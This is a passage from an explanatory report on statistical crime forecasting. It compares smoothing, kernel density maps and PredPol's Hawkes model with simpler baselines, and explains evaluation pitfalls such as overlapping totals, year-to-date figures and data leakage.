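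The simplest way is to pull each cell's average towards the average for all cells, which statisticians call shrinkage. A common version, the gamma-Poisson model, assumes that counts have Poisson noise and that the underlying rates vary between places according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Let m be the mean of the rates and v their variance across places, and let b = m/v. For a place with Y crimes in n periods, the best estimate of its rate is

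(Y + b · m) / (n + b)

This estimate is the average the place would have if its record included b extra periods at the citywide mean. The more the places' underlying rates differ, the smaller b is and the less the estimate shrinks toward that mean.

For example, the Philadelphia robbery counts in the previous section have a mean of 4.76 a year per block group, and the real differences between groups have a variance of about 20.9, so b is about 0.23 years. A block group with 15 robberies that year has an estimated rate of (15 + 0.23 × 4.76) / 1.23, or about 13.1 a year. A group with no robberies gets an estimate of 0.9, which is more sensible than treating robbery there as impossible.

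With less data, the estimate shrinks much more toward the mean. Measured in months, b is 2.7 and the mean is 0.4 robberies. A block group with three robberies in one month gets an estimate of 1.1 a month, while persistence would forecast three. The calculation assumes constant rates, so a forecaster who suspects drift would smooth the counts but give older ones less weight.

Shrinkage of this kind makes the predicted counts more accurate, but it doesn't change the hot-spot map if every cell has the same length of record. The formula then moves all the cells towards the same mean by the same proportion, which preserves their ranking. To change the ranking, a forecaster has to draw on data from some places more than others. Aldor-Noiman and colleagues did this in Washington by pooling tracts with similar rates, but forecasters more commonly use data from neighbouring places.

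### Smoothing over space

A kernel density estimate (KDE) spreads the risk from each crime over the surrounding area, so the estimate for each place also reflects crimes nearby. The bandwidth sets how far the risk spreads, much as the weight a sets how quickly exponential smoothing discounts older counts.

Spreading each past crime over a bell-shaped (Gaussian) mound with bandwidth h gives an estimate with the same noise as averaging crime over an area of 4πh². A bandwidth of 100 metres is therefore equivalent to averaging over nearly six cells of 150 by 150 metres, and one of 200 metres to about 22. Doubling the bandwidth quadruples the area and cuts the variance of the estimate to a quarter.

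A wide bandwidth blurs the map. A 200-metre bandwidth spreads some of the risk from a street of bars to the quiet park behind it, even if no crime has ever occurred in the park. Too much smoothing over space hides a small hot spot, just as too much smoothing over time hides a recent rise.

An ordinary KDE map also smooths over time, because it counts every crime in a chosen window equally and ignores older ones. It combines a moving average in time with a bell-shaped weighted average in space.

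An analyst has to choose the bandwidth and the window using only data that were available before the forecast. Otherwise, the settings will fit the noise in the test period, and the map will look more accurate than it could have been in use. Flaxman and colleagues could not make this mistake in the Portland contest because entries were due before the forecast period began. To forecast the first week of March 2017, they held out the matching week in each of five earlier years, trained their model on the remaining data and scored its maps on the held-out weeks. They repeated this for many settings and kept those with the best average score. The score was the prediction efficiency index (PEI), which is the number of crimes in the flagged area divided by the highest number that any area of the same size could have contained.

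No bandwidth or window was best across crime types and horizons. The choice mattered most for rare crimes. For one-week burglary forecasts, 44 percent of the settings scored zero, meaning their maps missed every burglary. For street crime and for all calls together, a range of settings gave similar results, as expected from the flat optimum for large counts. With only about 15 burglaries in a test week, some settings will score well by luck, and averaging over five years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

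Mohler and Porter, in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, describe another entry in the same contest. They fitted their models to data from before spring 2016, used data from that spring to choose between models and grids, and then refitted the chosen models on all the data up to the deadline.

### The model behind PredPol

PredPol was the best-known commercial system for predicting where crime would occur. According to *Predictive Policing* by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, it grew out of a collaboration in the early 2010s that included the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles. Investigative reports found that it was the most widely used system of its kind in the United States as of 2019. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and its competitor SoundThinking effectively bought it in 2023.

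The published model is a Hawkes process, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In such a process each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police areas into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and gave box n the following crime rate at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

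The background rate μₙ is constant and represents lasting features of the place. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each triggers θ further crimes on average, after an average delay of 1/ω. This is a mathematical version of the boost hypothesis from the previous section.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, which makes the average delay ten days. Box A has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day and box B has one of 0.04. Neither has had a recent burglary, so B ranks higher. A burglary in A then raises its rate to 0.05, and A outranks B for about four days, until the extra risk has faded from 0.03 to 0.02.

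Crime reports don't record which crimes are background crimes and which are aftershocks, so the software estimates the split by repeating two steps. First, it uses the current values of μ, θ and ω to calculate the probability that each crime was a background crime and the probability that it followed from each earlier crime. Then it recalculates the three values from those probabilities. For example, θ becomes the share of crimes that followed from earlier ones. In the trials, the software reran the estimation every morning on the previous 365 days of crime reports and printed the 20 highest-ranked boxes for each shift.

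The split also depends on how finely the model maps the background. If the background is too smooth to show a corner where crime is always high, the crimes there will look like aftershocks of one another. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) fits a Hawkes model with a kernel-smoothed background, so it needed a check of how the bandwidth affected its estimates.

### Is it a moving average?

The triggered part of the model is exponential smoothing under another name. Johnson and colleagues give an earlier form of the theory, in which the risk at a house in each period is the old risk times a constant below one, plus θ times the number of new burglaries. Exponential smoothing follows the same recipe, except that it multiplies the new count by a. In daily steps, with a = 1 − e^(−ω), the Hawkes forecast for tomorrow is very nearly

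μₙ + θ · Eₙ

where Eₙ is the exponentially smoothed count for the box.

The background rate is close to an average too. If a box has a long-run mean of Mₙ crimes a day, a share θ of them are aftershocks, so the background must be about (1 − θ)Mₙ. The forecast then becomes

(1 − θ) · Mₙ + θ · Eₙ

With θ = 0.3, the forecast is 70 percent historical average and 30 percent exponential smoothing. The blend of climatology and persistence in the previous section has the same form but uses last week's count instead of the smoothed one.

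Flaxman and colleagues show a similar link to KDE maps. If the extra risk after a crime stays constant for a fixed number of days and then disappears, and spreads over the surroundings as a bell-shaped curve, the triggered part of the Hawkes model is an ordinary KDE map of crimes in that window, multiplied by a constant. Adding several maps from successive windows, each with its own fitted weight, can approximate any pattern of decay in steps. Flaxman and colleagues used such maps in their own model, but to determine the logarithm of the crime rate, so the maps' effects multiply instead of adding up. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) combines exponential decay in time with a bell-shaped curve in space, which is more usual in predictive policing.

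The statistician Kristian Lum reached much the same conclusion from experience. Lum co-wrote a 2016 study that applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. In 2019, Lum told Motherboard, a technology news site, that despite the talk of seismographic models, the output was usually little different from "just a moving average".

Lum limited the remark to the data Lum had examined. PredPol said in its documents that its software could not predict drug use or possession, so Oakland's drug records weren't a typical application. PredPol did not answer Motherboard's question about whether it still used the self-exciting model in 2019. Motherboard's summary, that PredPol averages the places where arrests have happened, is less accurate than Lum's because the version in the field trials used crime reports.

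The remark is close to correct as a description of the mathematics. The fitted model adds a second time scale to a plain moving average, so a box can rank highly because it had many crimes over the past year or just in the past week. It also estimates from the data how quickly the effect of a crime fades and how much weight to give recent crimes, which an analyst using a moving average would have to guess. Mohler and colleagues regard the background rate as the main advance over earlier near-repeat maps, which used only recent crimes. If the estimated θ is close to zero or the decay is very slow, these additions make almost no difference, and the forecast is a long-run average.

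The Portland contest suggests that long averages supply much of the useful information for forecasting some crimes. One of Mohler and Porter's models gave each cell five exponentially smoothed counts of each crime type, with daily weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and estimated how much each should contribute. The average age of the data ranged from nine days to almost three years. Of the five averages of past burglaries, the model used only the longest to predict burglary, and it relied almost entirely on the longest average of past vehicle thefts to predict vehicle theft. For street crime, it combined the longest average with one that had an average age of about seven weeks. The fitting method tends to discard inputs that overlap with others, so a discarded average may still have contained some information. The model also used recent calls of other kinds, which were more numerous and therefore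 less noisy, to help predict burglary.

George Mohler, a co-author of both studies, was also PredPol's chief data scientist. The field trials compared the Hawkes model with maps drawn by crime analysts, not with a moving average of the same 365 days of reports, so they can't show how much accuracy the aftershock term added.

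## Do sophisticated models beat simple ones on precinct and city totals?

Researchers have compared complex models of precinct totals with smoothed averages of the same police records, a comparison the PredPol trials left out. The most thorough tests used data from Pittsburgh and Rochester, New York. Smoothing had the smallest average errors in both cities, but more complex models better predicted some large changes.

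An earlier study, *Evaluation of Alternative Crime Forecasting Models* (McPheters and Schlagenhauf, 1981), compared four methods on monthly counts from one city. The seasonal naive forecast, which police used to judge their results, usually had larger errors than two adaptive methods, Holt-Winters smoothing and Box-Jenkins models. Holt-Winters smoothing tracks a level, a trend and the seasons, and Box-Jenkins models forecast from past counts and past errors. For some crimes, the counts were so noisy that perhaps no method was accurate enough to show whether a crime-prevention programme had worked.

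### The Pittsburgh precincts

Gorr, Olligschlaeger and Thompson first described the Pittsburgh experiment in *Assessment of Crime Forecasting Accuracy for Deployment of Police* (2000). It also appears in the 2002 report for the US Department of Justice and in a journal article, *Short-term forecasting of crime* (2003). The researchers forecast five series in each of the city's six precincts: simple assault, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and emergency calls about drugs.

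To imitate real use, the researchers fitted every method to the previous five years of data, forecast one month ahead and recorded the error. They did this for each month from January 1996 to December 1998, which gave 36 forecasts per series.

The study compared persistence, the seasonal naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing and Holt smoothing, which adds a trend. It also tried seasonal factors estimated from each precinct's data and from citywide data. Crime in Pittsburgh had risen until 1992, fallen sharply until about 1995, then levelled off and slowly begun to rise again, so a good method had to discount old trends. The test didn't include the historical average, which weights all past data equally.

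Gorr and Olligschlaeger report that Holt smoothing with citywide seasonal factors had the lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The seasonal naive forecast did worst, with errors 37 percent higher on average. Smoothing was also significantly more accurate than persistence, but the report shows that gap only in a bar chart.

Noise alone could explain a gap of about 37 percent, because copying any single past count would produce about 41 percent more absolute error than forecasting the underlying rate, even if that rate never changed.

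### Persistence in two cities

The follow-up study, Cohen and Gorr's *Development of Crime Forecasting and Mapping Systems for Use by Police* (2005), gives figures for persistence. It uses the six million records mentioned in the previous section, extending the Pittsburgh data to 2001 and adding Rochester. It covers 84 months of forecasts in Pittsburgh and 72 in Rochester, and reports errors for the busiest half of the precincts and the busiest quarter of the car beats, which are smaller patrol districts.

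The table shows results for serious property crime. Except in the last row, each figure is a method's MAPE divided by the MAPE of simple exponential smoothing with citywide seasonal factors, which was the best method in all four columns. The last row gives that method's MAPE.

| Forecast | Pittsburgh precincts | Pittsburgh beats | Rochester precincts | Rochester beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, citywide seasonal factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
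| Persistence, citywide seasonal factors | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Smoothing, no seasonal factors | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Persistence | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.93 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Best method's MAPE | 9.4% | 18.2% | 10.5% | 19.1% |

Plain persistence had 15 percent more error than the best method in Pittsburgh's precincts and 24 percent more in Rochester's. Much of that gap arose because plain persistence doesn't adjust for the seasons. With the same seasonal adjustment as smoothing, persistence had only 3 percent more error in Pittsburgh's precincts and 11 percent more in Rochester's.

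Averaging over time mattered more in the car beats, where counts are smaller and noisier. Seasonally adjusted persistence was 11 percent worse than smoothing in Pittsburgh's beats and 17 percent worse in Rochester's. This fits the earlier calculation that the best smoothing weight rises with the size of the counts.

A forecast's apparent skill depends heavily on the baseline. In Pittsburgh's precincts, the best method had a skill of 48 percent against the seasonal naive forecast, 13 percent against persistence and 3 percent against seasonally adjusted persistence. Gorr and colleagues had concluded from the first experiment that practically any model was far more accurate than police practice, but police practice meant the seasonal naive forecast, the easiest of the three baselines to beat.

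Cohen and Gorr also tested more elaborate models, including one that used 20 census and land-use variables to estimate a separate seasonal pattern for each kind of neighbourhood. They expected it to improve the forecasts, but its errors in the car beats were higher than the best method's, by 4 percent in Pittsburgh and 1 percent in Rochester.

Another group of models used leading indicators, which are minor offences and emergency calls that may rise before serious crime does. Regressions on these indicators had errors 21 to 63 percent higher than smoothing in the car beats. In Pittsburgh's precincts, a version that used 12 months of every indicator had 2.75 times the error of smoothing, worse than even the seasonal naive forecast. It probably had too many coefficients to estimate reliably from six precincts. A neural network tested on the Pittsburgh beats had 34 percent more error than smoothing.

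### Why errors rise below 30 crimes a month

The size of the crime counts affected forecast accuracy more than anything else the Pittsburgh researchers examined. They regressed the percentage errors of simple exponential smoothing on the precinct, the type of crime, the strength of the trend and seasonal pattern, and the inverse of the average monthly count. Only the inverse count and an adjustment for simple assault were statistically significant. On the fitted curve, errors were around 20 percent at 30 crimes a month and rose rapidly at lower counts.

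Poisson noise produces much of this pattern. A forecaster who knows the underlying rate L has an average absolute error of about 0.8√L, or 0.8/√L as a share of the mean. Persistence has √2 times as much error, even if the rate is constant.

| Mean monthly count | Error with a known rate | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 36% |
| 30 | 15% | 21% |
| 100 | 8% | 11% |
| 300 | 5% | 7% |

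The threshold of 30 is just the point where the fitted curve crosses an error of 20 percent, and Cohen and Gorr admit they had no firm basis for choosing 20 percent as the acceptable limit. A department willing to accept 25 percent could forecast smaller areas.

At 30 crimes a month, the smoothing forecasts had an error of about 20 percent. Noise alone would cause an error of 15 percent, so even a perfect model could reduce the error by only about a quarter. Noise accounts for a little over half of the squared error. The rest presumably comes from real changes in the crime rate, imperfect estimates of the level and seasons, and clustered crimes. Percentage errors also exaggerate misses in months with few crimes.

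A persistence forecast would also have an error of about 20 percent in a precinct with a constant rate of 30, so that figure is weak evidence of skill without a baseline from the same series.

Forecasts have more room to improve in busy precincts. In 1993 to 1995, Pittsburgh averaged about 1,640 serious property crimes a month, or more than 270 per precinct. With counts that high, random noise would cause an error of about 5 percent, roughly half the 9.4 percent error from smoothing in the busier precincts. Real changes in crime probably caused much of the remaining error, but the leading-indicator models did not predict those changes well enough to reduce it.

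### Forecasting large changes

A police commander deciding where to send extra officers may care more about large changes in crime than about average error. Crime changes little in most months, so a method can achieve a low average error by predicting little change every time. Gorr and Olligschlaeger therefore ran a second experiment to test which models could predict large changes.

They divided Pittsburgh into 141 square cells, 4,000 feet (about ten blocks) on a side, after finding that counts in 1,500-foot cells were too small for reliable estimates. They forecast serious violent crime, serious property crime and drug calls one month ahead over the same 36 months, which gave 5,076 forecasts per model for each type.

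The baseline was Holt smoothing with citywide seasonal factors, the best performer in the first experiment. The other models were a regression and a small neural network, both using the previous month's leading indicators in each cell and its neighbours. For violent crime, the strongest indicator in the regression was the number of simple assaults in the same cell. Other indicators included reports of shots fired and criminal mischief.

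A forecast counted as an alarm if it was at least five violent crimes above or below the latest count. The alarm was correct if the actual count also changed by at least five in the same direction.

| Model | Large falls caught (of 92) | Correct fall alarms | Large rises caught (of 58) | Correct rise alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt smoothing | 24% | 22 of 33 | 7% | 4 of 18 |
| Regression | 41% | 38 of 64 | 7% | 4 of 12 |
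| Neural network | 22% | 20 of 28 | 38% | 22 of 74 |

The regression caught the most falls and the network caught the most rises. Only 30 percent of the network's alarms for rises were correct. Gorr and Olligschlaeger had suggested that a model might count as useful if half its alarms were. The network's alarms were still far better than chance, because large rises occurred in just 1.1 percent of cell-months. A department would have received about two alarms a month, with a correct one about every seven weeks, and would have missed 36 of the 58 large rises.

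The results for other crime types were less encouraging. For property crime, where a large change meant 15 or more, no model predicted more than four of the 47 large rises, and 42 of the regression's 45 alarms were false. For drug calls, smoothing and the regression each predicted 13 of 76 large rises, but smoothing raised 23 alarms and the regression raised 74.

#### Are the extra catches just extra alarms?

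A model can catch more surges just by raising more alarms, and the network raised four times as many alarms for rises in violent crime as smoothing did. To judge skill, we need to compare models that raised similar numbers of alarms. The follow-up allows this for violent crime in census tracts, counting a rise of two as large in Pittsburgh and a rise of three as large in Rochester.

In Pittsburgh, the network raised 1,653 alarms for large rises, of which 596 were correct. Holt smoothing with separate seasonal factors for each tract raised slightly more, 1,722, but only 421 were correct. The leading indicators therefore gave the network some useful information. Its advantage was smaller in Rochester, where 130 of its 393 alarms were correct, compared with 121 of 490 for simple smoothing with separate seasonal factors.

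Large falls are easier to forecast than large rises. Cohen and Gorr explain that a large fall often follows an unpredictable spike, when the count returns to its usual level. If a cell averages six violent crimes a month and has just recorded 13, a forecast of the average predicts a fall of seven.

This may explain part of the regression's success in predicting falls. The regression predicted serious violence from minor offences and calls, not from the previous month's serious violence, so a one-month spike didn't directly raise its next forecast. The historical average would also have changed little after a spike, but neither study tested that baseline. Persistence isn't a useful baseline here because it always predicts zero change, so it never raises an alarm.

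Cohen and Gorr recommend smoothing for judging whether last month's crime was unusual and leading-indicator models for warning of large changes. The evidence for recommending smoothing is stronger, because some form of it had the smallest average error in both cities, whether for precincts, car beats or groups of beats. Simple smoothing with citywide seasonal factors was always the best method or within about 3 percent of it.

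### Newer models

Many newer forecasting methods have appeared since these studies, but comparisons on crime counts often don't show whether they beat a good simple forecast. For example, *Forecasting Crime Rates Using Time Series Models* compares three models:

- **ARIMAX** forecasts from past values, past errors and an outside variable.
- **Prophet** adds together curves for the trend, the seasons and holidays.
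- **Bayesian structural time series** tracks a changing level and seasons and estimates the uncertainty of each.

Ranking these models against one another can't show whether the best one beats smoothing or persistence. The study also examines crime incidence as an outside variable, which would help forecasters only if they knew its value, or could predict it accurately, before the forecast month.

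*Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025) uses a seasonal naive threshold as its baseline, but the seasonal naive method was the weakest of the simple methods in Pittsburgh and Rochester. For monthly crime counts, the 36-month average from the Auckland comparison would be harder to beat.

Another new approach is the pretrained time-series model, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 or Google's TimesFM. Developers train these models on large collections of series from many fields, so users can forecast a new series without fitting a model to it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of either model on police crime counts, so it is unclear whether they would beat smoothing with citywide seasonal factors.

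The Pittsburgh results suggest that such a model could remove at most about a quarter of smoothing's error for a series with 30 crimes a month, because the rest is noise. For property crime in a busy precinct, it could remove up to about half, if past counts contain some warning of the changes that smoothing missed.

Researchers could test this on the original Pittsburgh counts for 1990 to 1998, which are freely available as *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting with Data from the Pittsburgh (Pennsylvania) Bureau of Police* (2015). They would also need newer data, because a pretrained model's training data may include the public counts.

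### Annual national forecasts

National crime totals are so large that Poisson noise hardly matters, but annual forecasts have few past years to draw on. Austin and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Forecasting US Crime Rates and the Impact of Reductions in Imprisonment*, fitted ARIMA models to annual rates from 1960 to 2015. These models forecast the change in crime from past changes, past forecast errors, inflation (adjusted for household income) and the previous year's imprisonment rate.

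In one-year-ahead tests for 2016 to 2020, Austin and Rosenfeld's model had an average error of 1.2 percent for violent crime and 1.6 percent for property crime. They did not report a naive baseline, but one can be calculated from their table of observed rates. From 2017 to 2020, repeating the previous year's rate would have given an average error of 2.4 percent for violent crime, compared with 1.4 percent for the model.

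Property crime was falling steadily, so a fairer baseline is to assume that the latest annual change will repeat. From 2018 to 2020, that rule would have had an average error of 2.7 percent, almost the same as the model's 2.6 percent. The model also had two advantages that a real forecaster would lack. It used the inflation rate of the year being forecast, and Austin and Rosenfeld chose between versions of the model partly by their errors in the test years.

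The forecasts for later years did worse. In a blog post, criminologist Andrew Wheeler (2023) compared them with the actual violent crime rates for 2021 and 2022 and with forecasts from a simpler ARIMA model that left out inflation and imprisonment. The last row of the table adds a persistence forecast, which repeats the 2020 rate.

| Violent crimes per 100,000 people | 2021 | Error | 2022 | Error |
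|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 387.0 | | 380.7 | |
| Austin and Rosenfeld | 404.1 | 4.4% | 409.3 | 7.5% |
| Wheeler's ARIMA model | 413.0 | 6.7% | 420.2 | 10.4% |
| Persistence | 398.5 | 3.0% | 398.5 | 4.7% |

Persistence beat both models. Two years are too few to be conclusive, and the 2021 figure is less certain than usual because the police agencies that reported data that year covered only about two-thirds of the population. Still, the result isn't surprising, because Austin and Rosenfeld's tests suggested that the crime rates "conform to a random walk", and persistence is hard to beat on that kind of series.

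Wheeler's main criticism of Austin and Rosenfeld's forecasts was that they had no prediction intervals, the ranges within which the actual rate should usually fall. The 95 percent interval from Wheeler's own model ran from 374 to 452 for 2021 and from 342 to 498 for 2022, and it contained the observed rate in both years. For 2025, the interval widened to between 260 and 575. Austin and Rosenfeld had predicted a rise from 404 in 2021 to 412 in 2025, which is far too small to distinguish from no change.

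## What goes wrong when the outcomes are smoothed as well?

Many published crime figures, such as a 12-month total updated every month, include some of the same crimes as the previous figure. These overlapping figures are easy to forecast even when crime itself is unpredictable. The annual crime rates in the previous section don't overlap.

A forecaster can smooth past counts as much as is useful, because the next raw count will show whether the smoothing helped. But if the analyst also smooths the series used to score the forecast, the outcome may include counts the forecaster already knew, or the inputs may include counts from the future.

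### Skill from pure noise

Suppose a precinct's weekly counts are independent, with a constant underlying rate L. An analyst replaces each count with the average of the latest four weeks, which has a variance of L/4. Successive averages share three of their four weeks, so their lag-one correlation is 0.75. Each week the average gains the newest count and loses the oldest, so the error of persistence (ignoring its sign) is

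[y(t+1) − y(t−3)] / 4

The mean squared error is 2L/16, or L/8, which is half the variance of the smoothed series. Persistence therefore appears to have 50 percent skill against the historical average, although its skill on the raw counts is minus 100 percent.

In the invented precinct from the first section, persistence missed the weekly counts for weeks five to eight by an average of five burglaries. The four-week averages ending in weeks four to eight were 13, 11, 11, 10 and 11. Persistence missed those by an average of one.

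For an average over k periods, the correlation is 1 − 1/k and the apparent skill of persistence is 1 − 2/k:

| Periods averaged | Lag-one correlation | Apparent skill of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 83% |
| 36 | 0.97 | 94% |

The last row matches an example from finance in O'Reilly's *Overlapping Observations*, where three-year averages of monthly returns share 35 observations with their neighbours.

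Comparing a model with persistence doesn't solve the problem. A model can add up the three known weeks and use the long-run mean for the fourth. Its squared error is L/16, half that of persistence, even though it doesn't predict how the new week will differ from that mean.

Smoothing can also create cycles where none exist, which statisticians call the Slutzky-Yule effect. McElroy (2012), in *The perils of inferring serial dependence from sample autocorrelations*, simulated 50 values of a four-term moving sum of random noise. Values more than three periods apart had no true correlation, yet their sample correlations rose and fell slowly as the gap between values grew. Some passed the usual significance threshold of 0.28, but none passed 0.46, the correct threshold for such a series.

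Smoothing the outcomes can make even a forecast that didn't use the data look more accurate. GraphPad's *Smoothing data can make it seem as though bad predictions (forecasts) are quite accurate* demonstrates this with random data and an unrelated prediction. Two unrelated series of 52 weekly values have a correlation beyond ±0.27 by chance about one time in 20. Smoothing both over four weeks raises that threshold to about ±0.45.

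### Rolling 12-month totals

The Real-Time Crime Index, which collects monthly figures from hundreds of US police agencies, lets users plot a rolling total of crimes over the latest 12 months. This removes the seasonal pattern and makes the trend easier to see. But each total shares 11 months with the one before, so the change between them is the newest month's count minus the count from the same month a year earlier. A persistence forecast of the rolling total therefore misses by exactly as many crimes as a seasonal naive forecast of the new month. Its percentage error is only about one-twelfth as large, because the total is about 12 times the monthly count.

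*There Were 14,000 Murders In The United States Last Year* (Asher, 2026) reports 7,205 murders in 2025 for the agencies in the current sample, or about 600 a month. If murders in these agencies had fallen by 20 percent from 2024, close to the drop that *U.S. murders on pace for largest one-year drop on record* (Axios, 2025) reported from the index, each month would have had about 150 fewer murders than the same month of 2024. The seasonal naive forecast would have been 25 percent too high. Persistence on the rolling total, which assumes no change, would have missed by only about 2 percent a month, and so would have looked accurate throughout a record fall.

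### Year-to-date figures

A year-to-date figure compares the crimes recorded so far this year with those recorded by the same date last year. As a forecast of the full-year change, it becomes more accurate every month, partly because more of the outcome has already happened.

Ratcliffe (2017), in *year to date comparisons and why we should stop doing them*, examined homicides in Philadelphia from 2007 to 2015. Homicides in January 2011 were up 57 percent on a year earlier, but the full year was up only 6 percent. The year-to-date change became more likely than not to stay within five percentage points of the full-year change only at the end of October. Wheeler, in *A statistical perspective on year-to-date metrics*, found a similar pattern for burglary in Cary, North Carolina, over 22 years. The average error was 34 percentage points in January, 11 in June, 6 in September and zero in December,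 when the forecast and the outcome were the same number.

Wheeler recommends forecasting only the months that remain in the year. Adding last year's counts for those months to this year's count so far reduced the January error from 34 points to 12. Such a forecast is also better scored on the remaining months alone, because including the months already counted makes the percentage error look smaller. Cary averaged 28 burglaries a month. If that rate were constant and known, a forecast made at the end of September would typically miss by about nine burglaries, which is 3 percent of the year's total but 11 percent of the total for the last three months.

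Year-to-date figures settle sooner in large samples. Asher (2023) found in *How Early Is Too Early For YTD Crime Stats?* that July figures from 75 large agencies were, on average, within about 2.5 points of the national change in murder. This gives some support to mid-year statements like the one in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, where Roberts (2026) used half-year figures from 36 cities to suggest that homicide would probably reach another historic low. Both Ratcliffe and Asher prefer rolling totals or averages for describing trends. These are steadier early in the year, but forecasting them runs into the overlap problem.

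### Future counts in the inputs

*4Cast Lab* (2026) defines leakage as the use in training of information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. Smoothing causes leakage if the filter is two-sided, meaning that it uses counts from both before and after each date. A centred three-week average, for example, is

z(t) = [y(t−1) + y(t) + y(t+1)] / 3

The invented precinct had 9, 18 and 10 burglaries in weeks seven to nine, so the centred average for week eight is 37/3. A model that forecasts week nine from this average and the raw counts for weeks seven and eight can calculate 3 × 37/3 − 9 − 18 = 10, the exact count. It would have zero error even if the counts were pure noise.

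Filling in a missing count can have the same effect. If week eight were missing and an analyst replaced it with the average of weeks seven and nine, the input would contain half of week nine's count. The Real-Time Crime Index has filled a few gaps from before 2023 by using a year's known total or averaging the rest of the year. This does little harm to a national trend line, but someone testing a monthly forecast on the affected agencies should leave out the filled months.

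Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or decomposing a whole series before dividing it into training and test data. This mistake is common in forecasting studies that first separate a series into slow and fast components, most of which do so improperly according to *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021). Dividing the data first isn't enough if the analyst then filters the entire test period at once, because each test input still contains later test counts. *VMDNet* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this in forecasts of electricity demand by decomposing each input window separately, using only observations available by the end of that window.

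A test can also use future information if it ignores publication delays. The Real-Time Crime Index publishes figures through May in mid-July, so a forecaster working on 1 July has data only through April. A test that forecasts July from June's count uses a number that wasn't available until mid-August.

### A deep-learning forecast for Los Angeles

Scores on a transformed series can be hard to interpret, as an early application of deep learning to crime shows. *Deep Learning for Real-Time Crime Forecasting and Its Ternarization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2017) divided most of Los Angeles into a 16 by 16 grid and forecast crime in each cell one hour ahead. It used 104,957 crimes from the last six months of 2015 and kept the last two weeks for testing.

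Hourly counts in a cell are mostly zeros with occasional spikes, and the neural network learned them poorly. Wang and colleagues therefore smoothed the data. They interpolated between neighbouring cells to double the grid's resolution in each direction, and replaced each hourly count with the number of crimes since midnight. After forecasting this running total, they reversed both steps to recover hourly counts.

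They compared the network with simpler methods in one cell. Their nearest-neighbour method worked best when it used only the latest value, which makes it persistence. These are the root mean squared errors:

| Forecast | Running total | Hourly count |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| ARIMA | 1.115 | 1.213 |
| Persistence | 1.168 | 1.236 |
| Historical average | 2.618 | 1.568 |

The network had the lowest error on both series. On running totals, its skill against the historical average was 92 percent, but that average did not include the crimes already recorded that day. A fair baseline would add the average count for the coming hour to the day's total so far, and its error would equal that of an ordinary hourly average.

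The historical average's hourly error of 1.568 also looks too high. Except at midnight, persistence on the running total amounts to predicting no crime in the next hour, and its error was 1.168. An hourly average should beat that unless crime had fallen by more than half. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they converted the baselines' forecasts into hourly counts. In their follow-up, *Graph-Based Deep Modeling and Real Time Forecasting of Sparse Spatio-Temporal Data* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2018), the average had a lower hourly error than persistence in one Los Angeles zip code, 0.904 compared with 1.193.

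The lowest error in the 2017 paper, 0.207, was for running totals across the whole grid, with no naive baseline for comparison. The area averaged about 0.09 crimes per cell per hour. If crimes were independent, a forecaster who knew every cell's underlying rate would still have an error of about 0.30. The reported error may be lower because Wang and colleagues scored the interpolated grid, where the added values are averages of neighbouring cells and so less noisy. That alone would reduce the 0.30 to about 0.22, and interpolating between hours would reduce it further. Wang and colleagues don't specify which grid they scored.

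Future counts could have leaked into the inputs only if the interpolation was between hours, which the paper also does not specify. A running total uses only earlier hours, and interpolation between cells uses only counts from the same hour, so neither causes leakage. But if the running total is 4 at three o'clock and 7 at four o'clock, interpolating between hours gives 5.5 for half past three, and a model that receives the 4 and the 5.5 can calculate the 7.

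The 2018 paper describes such half-hour values and, as a precaution against this leak, its network skipped the value immediately before the one it was forecasting. The 2017 paper refers to "temporal super resolution", but its algorithm uses that name for the running total, so it's unclear whether Wang and colleagues also interpolated between hours. The 2017 paper doesn't give enough detail to establish whether leakage occurred.

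Even with the precaution, the 2018 results need checking. In the same zip code, a network trained on raw hourly counts had an error of 0.858, which is a skill of 10 percent against the average. With running totals and half-hour values, the error was 0.491 and the skill was about 70 percent. The transformed series contains no legitimate information that the hourly counts lack. Smoother data may have been easier to learn from, but the gain is large enough to justify a rerun in which the researchers rebuild the inputs hour by hour.

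### When a smoothed outcome is reasonable

A police planner may care about the underlying crime rate rather than next week's exact count, because staffing decisions depend on the rate. A forecast that gets the rate right shouldn't score badly because of noise in the count. In that case, smoothing the outcome can make a comparison clearer, provided that every count in the smoothed outcome comes after the forecast date.

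In the earlier example with a constant rate of 4 burglaries a week, the mean squared error on single weeks was 4.31 for the 13-week average and 5 for the four-week average, so the longer average was 14 percent better. When the forecasts are scored on the mean of the next four weeks, the errors fall to 1.31 and 2, and the longer average is 35 percent better. The gap between the errors is the same, but it is a larger share of the total because averaging the outcomes reduces their noise.

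Given enough weeks, an analyst can also use raw counts to tell which forecast estimates the rate better, because independent noise adds the same expected amount to every forecast's squared error. The analyst can therefore score forecasts on later raw counts, or on totals for separate periods such as January, February and March. The inputs should come from one-sided filters, such as exponential smoothing, which use only counts available on the forecast date.

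If the outcome has to be a rolling total, the baseline and the model should both start from the 11 known months and add a forecast for the twelfth. The known months then cancel out of the errors, so the skill score is the same as for the new month alone.

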